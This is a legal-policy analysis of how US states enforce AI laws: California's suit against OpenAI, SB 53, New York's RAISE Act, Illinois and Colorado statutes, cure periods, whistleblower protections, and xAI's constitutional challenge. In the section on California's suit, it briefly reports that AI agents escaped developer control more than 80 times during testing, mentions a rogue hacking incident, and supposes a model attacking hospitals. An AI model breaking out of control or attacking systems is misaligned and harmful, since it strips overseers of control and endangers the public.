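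The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders, the return of money or property, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the suit.

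The older laws allow broader remedies than SB 53 and cover more kinds of misleading statements. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, while the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, so the attorney general would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to one of those subjects. Unfair competition law has no such limit. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because violating another statute can count as an unlawful business practice under unfair competition law.

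The smaller unit penalty may also produce a larger total, because California courts can count misleading communications separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The total could be much smaller if a court counted incidents instead. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than one SB 53 penalty.

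OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major labs have found. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar breakouts. His objection is a fair criticism of a system in which one official chooses the defendants, but it is not a defense to the claims. The state also alleges specific monitoring failures at OpenAI, and the case will depend on whether it can prove them.

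Other states have also relied on general law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers about the attack. The coalition's letter cited possible violations of "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (quoted in City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). Attorneys general can therefore act together without a frontier law, which eases staff shortages in individual offices.

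California has apparently not used SB 53's penalties in the law's first year, although a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own framework.

### Getting the documents

Colorado's attorney general could demand a company's compliance documents without any sign of a violation (§§ 6-1-1702(7) and 6-1-1703(9)). Handing them over did not waive attorney-client privilege, so a company could not easily refuse on that ground.

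The RAISE Act contains no equivalent power. New York's attorney general can use general investigative subpoenas, as California's did with OpenAI in the fall of 2026, but in California this led to a dispute over OpenAI's response. The complaint, as CyberScoop quoted it in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

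A statutory list of documents would leave less room for argument about what a company has to produce. New York's office could create part of such a list by rule, since § 1429 lets it consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks and information gathered after an incident. Until it does, the state depends heavily on what companies publish and on employees who are willing to talk.

### Whistleblowers

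SB 53 makes an exception to the attorney general's exclusive enforcement for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its Labor Code provisions protect them when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees.

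That limit matters most to an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code § 1102.5, can lead to damages, but it mainly protects reports of legal violations. Because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, a company could lawfully release an alarming model. An engineer fired for reporting it might get her job back but no compensation for her losses.

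Section 20 of the Illinois act prohibits retaliation, but under § 25(d) the act cannot be read to create a private right to sue. The legislature therefore also amended the state's Whistleblower Act to cover reports of violations of the new law. That act already lets employees sue for remedies such as reinstatement and back pay, and the amendment protects every employee, including those with no safety duties. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on Labor Law § 740, which protects reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and allows suits for lost pay. On remedies, at least, SB 53's own provision is the weakest of the three.

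The 2024 Colorado Act had no whistleblower provision. Frontier laws need whistleblowers more, because a loan applicant can see that a lender refused her, but nobody outside a frontier developer can see when it skips a test.

### Should victims be able to sue?

Consumer advocates regard the lack of a private right of action as a serious gap. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* warns readers that they cannot sue under the Illinois Act over harm caused by AI. This is correct, but victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

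Supporters of private suits have two better arguments. First, penalties do not compensate anyone, and in Illinois they go into a fund for the attorney general's projects. Second, an attorney general who is the only enforcer may have reasons not to sue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a future attorney general might decide against such a suit.

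Opponents can reply that private suits fit the frontier laws badly. If a developer fails to publish a framework, members of the public lose nothing that a jury could measure, and lawyers might bring class actions over paperwork errors in the hope of a settlement. A private right of action would probably also have reduced support for the Illinois Act. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Act, that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. In California, a proposed ballot initiative on children's use of AI did include a private right of action, in a package that Jenner & Block described as more aggressive than the state had been willing to enact.

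SB 53 may leave a little room for private suits, because its penalty section reserves only the civil penalty to the attorney general. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful practices, and courts have sometimes allowed this even when the underlying statute gave no private right to sue. A business that bought access to a model because of a false safety claim might use that law to get its money back. The New York and Illinois laws disclaim private suits more explicitly.

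As a compromise, states could let any resident ask a court to order a developer to publish a missing document, but not to award damages. The federal Clean Water Act similarly lets citizens sue polluters, with any penalties going to the government. This would suit violations that outsiders can see, such as a missing framework or transparency report, and would give lawyers little reason to bring weak cases. It would not help when a developer breaks a promise internally, because the public would have no evidence of it.

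## Cure periods

A cure period is the time a company gets to fix a violation after the state notifies it and before the state may sue. Colorado's 2026 act and Texas's HB 149 allow 60 days, while the three frontier laws allow none. Most violations of the frontier laws are not catastrophes, and a company could easily fix some of them, so the usual explanation, that nobody can undo a catastrophe, does not fully account for the difference.

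### How a cure period works

Suppose Colorado's attorney general finds in 2027 that the online lender from the earlier examples never tells refused applicants what part its credit-scoring tool played in the decision. If the attorney general's notice of violation reaches the lender on March 1, the lender has until April 30 to correct the problem. If it does, the state cannot sue over that violation.

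The argument for cure periods is that companies misread new laws, and a letter fixes the problem faster than a lawsuit and at a lower cost, which matters to a small office. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the 2026 act in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The argument against a cure period is that a company can ignore the law until the state sends it a letter. In the earlier example, the lender saved $100,000 by leaving out 5,000 explanations, but faced an expected penalty of $250,000. With a guaranteed cure period, it could spend the $100,000 on sending the explanations only if the state wrote to it. If the odds of that were one in 400, its expected cost would be $250.

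State privacy acts made cure periods familiar. California's gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation, and Colorado's and Connecticut's gave them 60. All three states later let the guarantee lapse, California at the start of 2023 and the other two at the start of 2025, because they had meant it only to help companies adjust to a new law. Connecticut's attorney general now decides case by case whether to offer a cure period. Virginia's 30-day period has no end date.

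### Colorado's three versions

The Colorado General Assembly's 2024 bill, as introduced, followed Connecticut's plan. For one year from July 1, 2025, the state had to give a company notice and 60 days to cure, but only if the state decided that the opportunity was "warranted", so a company had no guarantee even then. After that year, the state could weigh the six factors taken from Connecticut's privacy act, which include the likelihood of injury to the public and the safety of people or property.

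The bill also contained a defense for companies that found their own violations through user feedback or adversarial testing. To use it, a company had to cure the violation within 60 days of discovering it, notify the state and supply evidence that it had mitigated any harm.

The version that Governor Polis signed kept the defense but dropped the 60-day deadline, the notice to the state and the evidence about harm. Section 6-1-1706(3) added internal review as a way of discovering a violation. The company also had to follow a recognized risk framework. This defense gave companies a better incentive than a cure period does, because a lender that waited for the attorney general to find the problem would have lost the defense.

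However, removing the requirement for evidence about harm left the meaning of "cures" unclear. For example, if the lender's own review found that its cutoff score unlawfully disfavored recent immigrants, the lender might lower the cutoff for future applicants. The act did not specify whether it also had to reconsider the people it had already refused. Under the introduced bill, the lender could hardly have shown that it had mitigated the harm without reconsidering them.

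The 2026 Act removed the defense and restored the 60-day cure period. Rice called the new provision an "explicit 60-day right to cure", but under § 6-1-1706(3), the attorney general must send a notice only if the office considers a cure possible, a condition that the state's privacy act also contained. The office can also skip the cure period if it can demonstrate that the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

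The exception for knowing violations reduces the incentive to wait, because the lender that left out explanations to save money would not qualify for a cure period. But the state would need proof, such as internal emails, to refuse one. The word "repeatedly" is harder to apply. If each refused applicant counts as a separate violation, as under Colorado's penalty rules, almost any systematic mistake is a repeated violation, and few companies would get a cure period. A court would probably apply this exception only to companies that broke the law again after an earlier violation.

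If the state discovers a further violation during a lawsuit, the court may treat a fix within 60 days of written notice as a reason to reduce the penalty. Starting in 2028, the attorney general must also report each January how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to fix the violation in time. The whole subsection, including the reporting duty, expires on January 1, 2030, so Colorado will get reports in 2028 and 2029 but none covering the last year of the cure provision.

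Texas's HB 149 is more generous. The attorney general must give notice and cannot sue if the company cures the violation within 60 days, documents the cure in a written statement and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Its discrimination ban covers only intentional discrimination, so Texas lets companies cure even deliberate violations, and Colorado's exception is meant to prevent such cures. Texas does set much higher penalties for violations a court finds incurable.

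| | Colorado bill as introduced | 2024 Colorado Act | 2026 Colorado Act | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cure after notice | 60 days | None | 60 days | 60 days |
| Exceptions | If the state finds a cure unwarranted | Not applicable | Incurable, knowing or repeated violations | None for intent |
| End date | Optional after the first year | Not applicable | January 1, 2030 | None |
| Defense for violations the company finds itself | Yes, with a 60-day limit | Yes, with no fixed limit | No | Yes |

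### No cure period in the frontier laws

New York's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer under § 1427 of the RAISE Act without first giving it time to fix the violation. The penalty section of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), § 22757.15, covers the same four kinds of violation and also has no cure period. The penalty section of the Illinois Act (§ 25) has none either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes that act as modeled substantially on the New York and California laws.

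The frontier laws do contain several gentler provisions, including an exception to the ban on misleading statements. The New York State Senate put its version in § 1421(4)(b). The exception covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly but carelessly claims its model cannot help with biological weapons is still liable. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California added its version in the same round of amendments that lowered the maximum penalty. The legislature thus eased the burden on companies by narrowing what counts as a violation instead of giving them time to fix one.

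Section 1422(3)(c) of the RAISE Act lets a developer amend an incident report if it learns more after filing. This makes the 72-hour deadline easier to meet, because engineers can report what they know by then and correct it later. The developer "may" amend but does not have to. If it discovers that its first report badly understated an incident and doesn't correct the report, the state would have to argue that the report had become a misleading statement. A duty to correct material errors would be better.

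Under § 1422(2)(a), a large developer can also negotiate the schedule for its quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. A company that expects to finish a major assessment in May could avoid a violation in April by asking in advance for a later date.

The closest thing to a cure incentive is the $1,000 daily penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement. A company that corrects the statement after five days still owes up to $5,000, but one that waits a year owes up to $365,000.

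### Which violations could a company fix?

The argument from irreversible harm assumes that a violation causes the harm or at least leads to it. A company can violate § 1427 in four ways, and the argument applies more strongly to some of them than to others.

| Violation | Could the developer cure it? | Does the argument from irreversible harm apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete document | Usually, by publishing or sending it | Weakly |
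| Misleading statement | Partly, by correcting it | Only if someone relied on it in a dangerous way |
| Unreported incident | Rarely in time to be useful | Strongly, if the danger continues |
| Breach of the company's own framework | Depends on the broken promise | Strongly for some promises |

Missing documents are the easiest violations to fix. If a developer's framework covers nine of the ten required topics but omits how the developer updates it, the developer can write the missing passage in a week, and the omission is unlikely to have caused any deaths. A cure period would be especially reasonable under New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail", because a company may honestly misjudge how much detail the state expects. The case for a cure period is weaker when a model goes on sale without its transparency report. The developer can still publish the report, but customers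 will have used the model without it.

A developer can correct a misleading statement, but others may already have acted on it. If a company falsely claims that outside experts found its model safe, a hospital might connect the model to its systems before the correction. There is also less reason for a cure period here, since the good-faith exception already protects honest and reasonable mistakes. It would mostly help companies that had lied or been careless, by letting them keep a false claim in place until the state objected.

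A 60-day cure period would defeat the purpose of the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The 60 days would start only after the state had learned of the incident and written to the company. If a model were still attacking hospitals, a report two months late would be nearly useless. The argument about irreversible harm is therefore convincing here, but only while the danger is current. A late report on an incident that ended months ago could still help the state understand what happened.

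Breaches of a framework vary the most in whether they can be cured. A company that missed a promised annual training session for its safety staff could hold it late. If it released a model without a promised test of the model's ability to help with pathogens, it could run the test afterwards and shut off API access if the model failed. But it could not recall weights that it had published, or that were stolen after it ignored its promised security measures.

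A cure period would also create a problem that privacy law does not have, because each frontier developer writes the rule it has to follow. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. If California had sent OpenAI a notice with 60 days to cure, OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed sentence, published a justification within 30 days and argued that it now complied. To prevent this, a drafter would have to require the company to keep its original promise.

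Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to deny a cure for some violations, but not all. Colorado's wording mostly solves this problem because the attorney general offers a cure only where one is possible. A frontier law could do the same, or list the violations that qualify for a cure.

Other reasons explain the omission better. Large frontier developers have lawyers and far more than $500 million in revenue, so they need less help with a new law than a 60-person lender does. They also had time to prepare. The Illinois Act takes effect almost six months after Governor Pritzker signed it, and some of its duties, including the audit, do not begin until January 2028. New York gave developers about nine months after the March 2026 rewrite. Finally, the attorneys general do not have to sue over every violation and can still send an informal letter. Penalties depend on severity, and a court can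 impose a small fine on a company that fixed its mistake quickly. Without a cure period, a company loses only the certainty that it will not be penalized for its first mistake.

### What happened under the privacy acts

No state has published figures on cure periods under an AI statute, so the best evidence comes from privacy enforcement. In July 2021, a year after California began enforcing its privacy act, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office reported that 75 percent of the businesses it had notified came into compliance within the 30-day cure period. The rest were still within that period or under investigation. Sephora, the cosmetics retailer, did not cure its violations in time and paid $1.2 million in a 2022 settlement.

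Connecticut's legislature required its attorney general to publish the number of notices, the kinds of violation and how many companies cured the violations. In February 2024, Attorney General William Tong's office reported that it had sent more than a dozen notices in the law's first six months. Many were about privacy policies that left out required information about consumers' rights, and companies generally corrected them quickly.

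TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace, was an exception. Tong's office sent it a notice in November 2023 about a hard-to-read privacy policy and broken tools for exercising privacy rights. According to the office, the company repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems when it had not. TicketNetwork paid $85,000 to settle in July 2025, 20 months after the notice. The case is a reason to copy Texas's requirement that companies provide documents proving the cure, since a state that accepts a company's word may close a case too early.

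These figures suggest that most companies comply once they get a letter, at least when the violation is visible on a website and easy to fix. They are much weaker evidence that the law deters violations, because they leave out companies that got no letter. If 1,000 companies break a law, the state writes to 20 and 15 of them comply, 985 are still breaking it. Companies in Connecticut also had more than a year to prepare before the act took effect, and the attorney general still found basic omissions.

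A state could write to every large frontier developer, so hundreds of violators would not go uncontacted. Officials can spot a missing or incomplete framework the same way they spot a deficient privacy policy, by checking a public document against a list of required contents. A short cure period, perhaps 14 days, would probably work well for that violation and let a small office spend its time on harder cases. But officials can't see skipped safety tests from outside. If an employee or auditor revealed one, a guaranteed cure period would cancel the penalty in one of the few cases where the state had caught the company.

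## Colorado's repeal and the constitutional challenge

Governor Polis had doubted Colorado's 2024 Act from the day he signed it, but two years of complaints about its cost only delayed it. Within five weeks in spring 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and the legislature repealed it. The 2026 Colorado Act, which replaced it, includes a 60-day cure period. No court ruled on whether the 2024 Act was constitutional, so a company challenging a frontier law can still use most of the same arguments.

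### From reservations to repeal

*“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (The Sum & Substance) reports that the bill passed the Colorado House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reports that trade groups such as the Consumer Technology Association urged Governor Polis to reject it. He signed it but asked industry leaders and others to help refine it before it took effect.

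xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes his signing statement, which contained two objections. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition. He also wrote that discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional conduct, while this act regulated results "regardless of intent".

Within weeks, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, announced that they wanted to revise it, but the legislature left it unchanged. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser, joined by a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, asked for a delay until January 2027. In August, Weiser called the bill "really problematic", and Polis convened a special session partly to fix it. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, legislators could agree only on a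 later start date, June 30, 2026.

When xAI sued on April 9, 2026, no legislator had yet introduced an amending bill, and the session was due to end in mid-May. The Justice Department intervened on April 24, and the court stayed enforcement on April 27. The General Assembly then passed the replacement before the session ended, and Polis signed it on May 14.

### Cost, federal pressure and legal weakness

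Colorado's own officials wanted a different law long before the federal government attacked this one, because of complaints about its cost. The rewrite addressed those complaints by removing the risk programs and yearly impact assessments that businesses would have had to staff and pay for. But the same complaints had led only to a delay in 2025, so they do not fully explain why the legislature acted in 2026.

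On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order singled out Colorado's law, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. It directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with laws identified as onerous would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money, to the extent federal law allowed.

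The order relied on lawsuits, funding conditions, federal agencies and a request to Congress, since a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order alone. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Colorado case was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law.

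Colorado legislators faced both the lawsuit and a deadline when they repealed the 2024 Act. If they adjourned in May without passing a bill, the Act would take effect in June. The lawsuit probably added urgency and gave the Act's supporters a reason to accept less, but the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the repeal.

Legal weakness is the least established of the three causes. No judge found a defect in the act. Weiser agreed to the stay, but he had wanted the law changed for nearly two years and had little reason to spend money defending a text he disliked. The legislature also kept discrimination as the act's subject and told courts how to divide fault under existing discrimination laws. It seems to have acted more to cut compliance costs than to concede a constitutional problem.

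### The case against the 2024 Act

xAI described Grok, its general-purpose chatbot, as a high-risk system under the act because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers to process applications. Its complaint contains six claims, two about speech, two about interstate commerce, one about vagueness and one about equal protection. Colorado never filed an answer, because the stay suspended the deadline, so the replies below come from the act's text and general legal principles.

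**Equal protection.** The Fourteenth Amendment requires a state to justify any racial classification under strict scrutiny, by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (§ 6-1-1701(1)(b)(I)(B)). xAI argued that a company could therefore escape the duty of care by building a model that favored some groups, while a company with a neutral model remained subject to it.

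The federal government made the broader argument that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes makes companies use race and sex when they build and run their models, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The lender from the earlier examples could close the gap in approval rates by lowering its cutoff score for recent immigrants alone, which would itself be discrimination.

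Colorado could have replied that the lender had other options, such as dropping address history from the score or lowering the cutoff for everyone. The act also covered only *unlawful* differences in impact, so it did not require equal approval rates. Colorado could have defended the exemption by pointing out that a lender that advertises in immigrant neighborhoods widens its applicant pool without changing anyone's score. The exemption is harder to defend where it covers customers, because a lender could also gain customers by approving more people from a favored group.

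**Compelled speech.** xAI argued that the duty of care would force it to retrain or restrict Grok, changing what the model tells users. It also objected to requirements that it publish how it managed discrimination risks and give documents to deployers and the attorney general.

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a state forces someone to speak. The Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision allows a more lenient test for purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech. xAI argued that this exception did not apply, because the documents were not advertising and researchers disagree about how to define and measure bias. It added that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. State testing would not fully replace the documents, however, because testing a credit tool would not reveal the cutoff that a particular lender had chosen, and the gap between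 groups depends on that cutoff.

**Interstate commerce.** The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were and wherever the decision was made. xAI gave the example of a Colorado resident who visits a health company's office in another state, where staff use Grok in a medical decision. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to strike down state laws merely because they affect business elsewhere, but it distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

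xAI also relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. It stressed that the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination. Colorado could have pointed out that the act applied only to companies doing business in the state, and a court might have read it as limited to decisions with a real connection there.

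**Vagueness.** A law must give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI asked whether one consumer's complaint would be a "credible report" of discrimination, and how general a "general statement" of a system's uses had to be. It also argued that the act defined a substantial factor so broadly that even a spreadsheet listing job applicants' names and grades might count. That was a good criticism, but xAI's attack on "reasonable care" was weaker, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations. The attorney general could also have clarified terms by rule, but xAI saw that power as a further danger, since the same official would interpret the law and choose whom to sue.

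### A stay without a ruling

The court had not ruled on the merits of any of these claims as of November 16, 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request to pause the case, mainly to save them the cost of litigating.

Under the order, xAI must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the 2024 Act or its replacement. The injunction would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general may not investigate or sue over any violation that occurs before the court rules on the request or within 14 days after the ruling.

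The order also covers any replacement the legislature enacted in the 2026 session, including the 2026 Act. Suppose Colorado adopts final rules on February 1, 2027, xAI files on March 1 and the court rules on June 1. The attorney general could not pursue any violation on or before June 15, although the act will have been in effect since January 1. As written, this limit on enforcement protects every company, not just xAI. The order sets no date for the case to resume if Colorado never adopts rules. Refused applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws, because the order binds only the attorney general.

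### The same claims against the frontier laws

| Claim | Target in the 2024 Colorado Act | Target in the frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Duty to prevent unequal impact, and the diversity exemption | None |
| Vagueness | Who is covered and what they must do | Mainly what companies must do |
| Compelled speech | Statements about discrimination risk | Published frameworks and transparency reports |
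| Interstate commerce | Decisions about Colorado residents anywhere | Developers and records in other states |

The equal-protection claim does not carry over to the frontier laws, because they do not classify people by protected traits or require equal outcomes. They do treat companies differently by revenue, but courts uphold that kind of economic distinction if there is any rational basis for it.

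This also makes federal intervention harder. The Colorado court let the United States intervene because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. That right would not apply to a challenge to SB 53 based only on speech and commerce claims, so the government would need the court's permission to intervene, another statute granting a right to do so, or a suit of its own.

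The numerical thresholds leave little room for a vagueness argument about coverage, because a company can calculate its own computing total and revenue. The duties are less precise. A developer may reasonably wonder when an incident shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk, or how much detail New York expects in a framework. But each company writes its own framework, so it would have little basis to claim that it lacked notice of the commitments in it.

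The compelled-speech claim is much more serious. A large developer has to publish its approach to catastrophic risk even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. A state could reply that the company may publish its own opinion, but that may not be enough. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which xAI cites, the federal appeals court covering California ruled against a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, even though those companies had also written their own policies.

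xAI's argument that companies already publish the information would fit SB 53 even better than Colorado's act. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the ground that it would formalize existing practice. The states can answer that voluntary disclosure is inconsistent and that a company can stop at any time.

The frontier states have a better answer than Colorado did to the argument that the government could do the testing itself. A state can't test an unreleased model without access to it, and none of the three laws gives the state that access. Whether a company ran a promised test is also a question of fact, unlike its opinion about hate speech. Incident reports seem safest from challenge, since they go to officials in confidence and resemble accident reports that companies in other industries already file. The framework is more exposed to challenge because it mixes facts with predictions about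 disputed risks.

The closest court test involves another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* presents xAI's suit against AB 2013 as a test of AI transparency law. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block AB 2013, finding that xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). The ruling helps California, but it came early in the case and does not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, and a list of data sources is less controversial than a statement about catastrophic risk.

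The Commerce Clause claim is weakest against California, because a state can regulate companies based there, and xAI's complaint lists itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as headquartered in California. New York and Illinois regulate the same companies from out of state. New York limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a model that a company trains and uses only in California seems to fall outside it. Illinois will require an auditor to examine records that a developer may keep entirely in California, which gives a challenger a better example of a state reaching beyond its borders.

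Under the *Pike* test, companies could cite the different reporting deadlines and Illinois's separate audit as burdens on interstate commerce. The states could reply that a developer can publish nearly the same framework everywhere, and that a pandemic or major cyberattack would harm their residents wherever the model was trained. California and New York also included legislative findings in their laws, which Colorado's 2024 law did not.

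### Federal action against disclosure rules

The executive order gives the Justice Department a reason to look beyond discrimination laws. Section 4 directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which closely matches the argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Under section 6, the Federal Communications Commission must then consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order also calls for legislation to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and state procurement but none for catastrophic risk.

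Congress could do this with much less legal doubt. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The bill would therefore adopt the central idea of the states' frontier laws while suspending most or all of those laws. Colorado's rules for lenders and employers might survive, because they target the use of AI in decisions.

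### From duties of conduct to disclosure

The 2026 Act made Colorado's law more like the existing frontier AI laws. Under the 2024 Act, a lender had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The replacement relies mainly on disclosure and record-keeping, although the lender still has a few duties toward applicants it refuses. California had similarly dropped SB 1047's duty of care, and New York had dropped the original RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models. Nothing in the court record or the officials' statements suggests that SB 53 was Colorado's template, so the state probably made the change because its governor and industry raised similar objections.

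The change removes most of what the Justice Department attacked, because a company with no duty to prevent unequal outcomes has less reason to adjust its model by race or sex. xAI's objection to compelled disclosure still applies, because Colorado kept disclosure duties. The April order allows xAI to amend its complaint to challenge the new act. A ruling on that claim would not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois, but lawyers on both sides of a challenge to those states' frontier laws would cite it.
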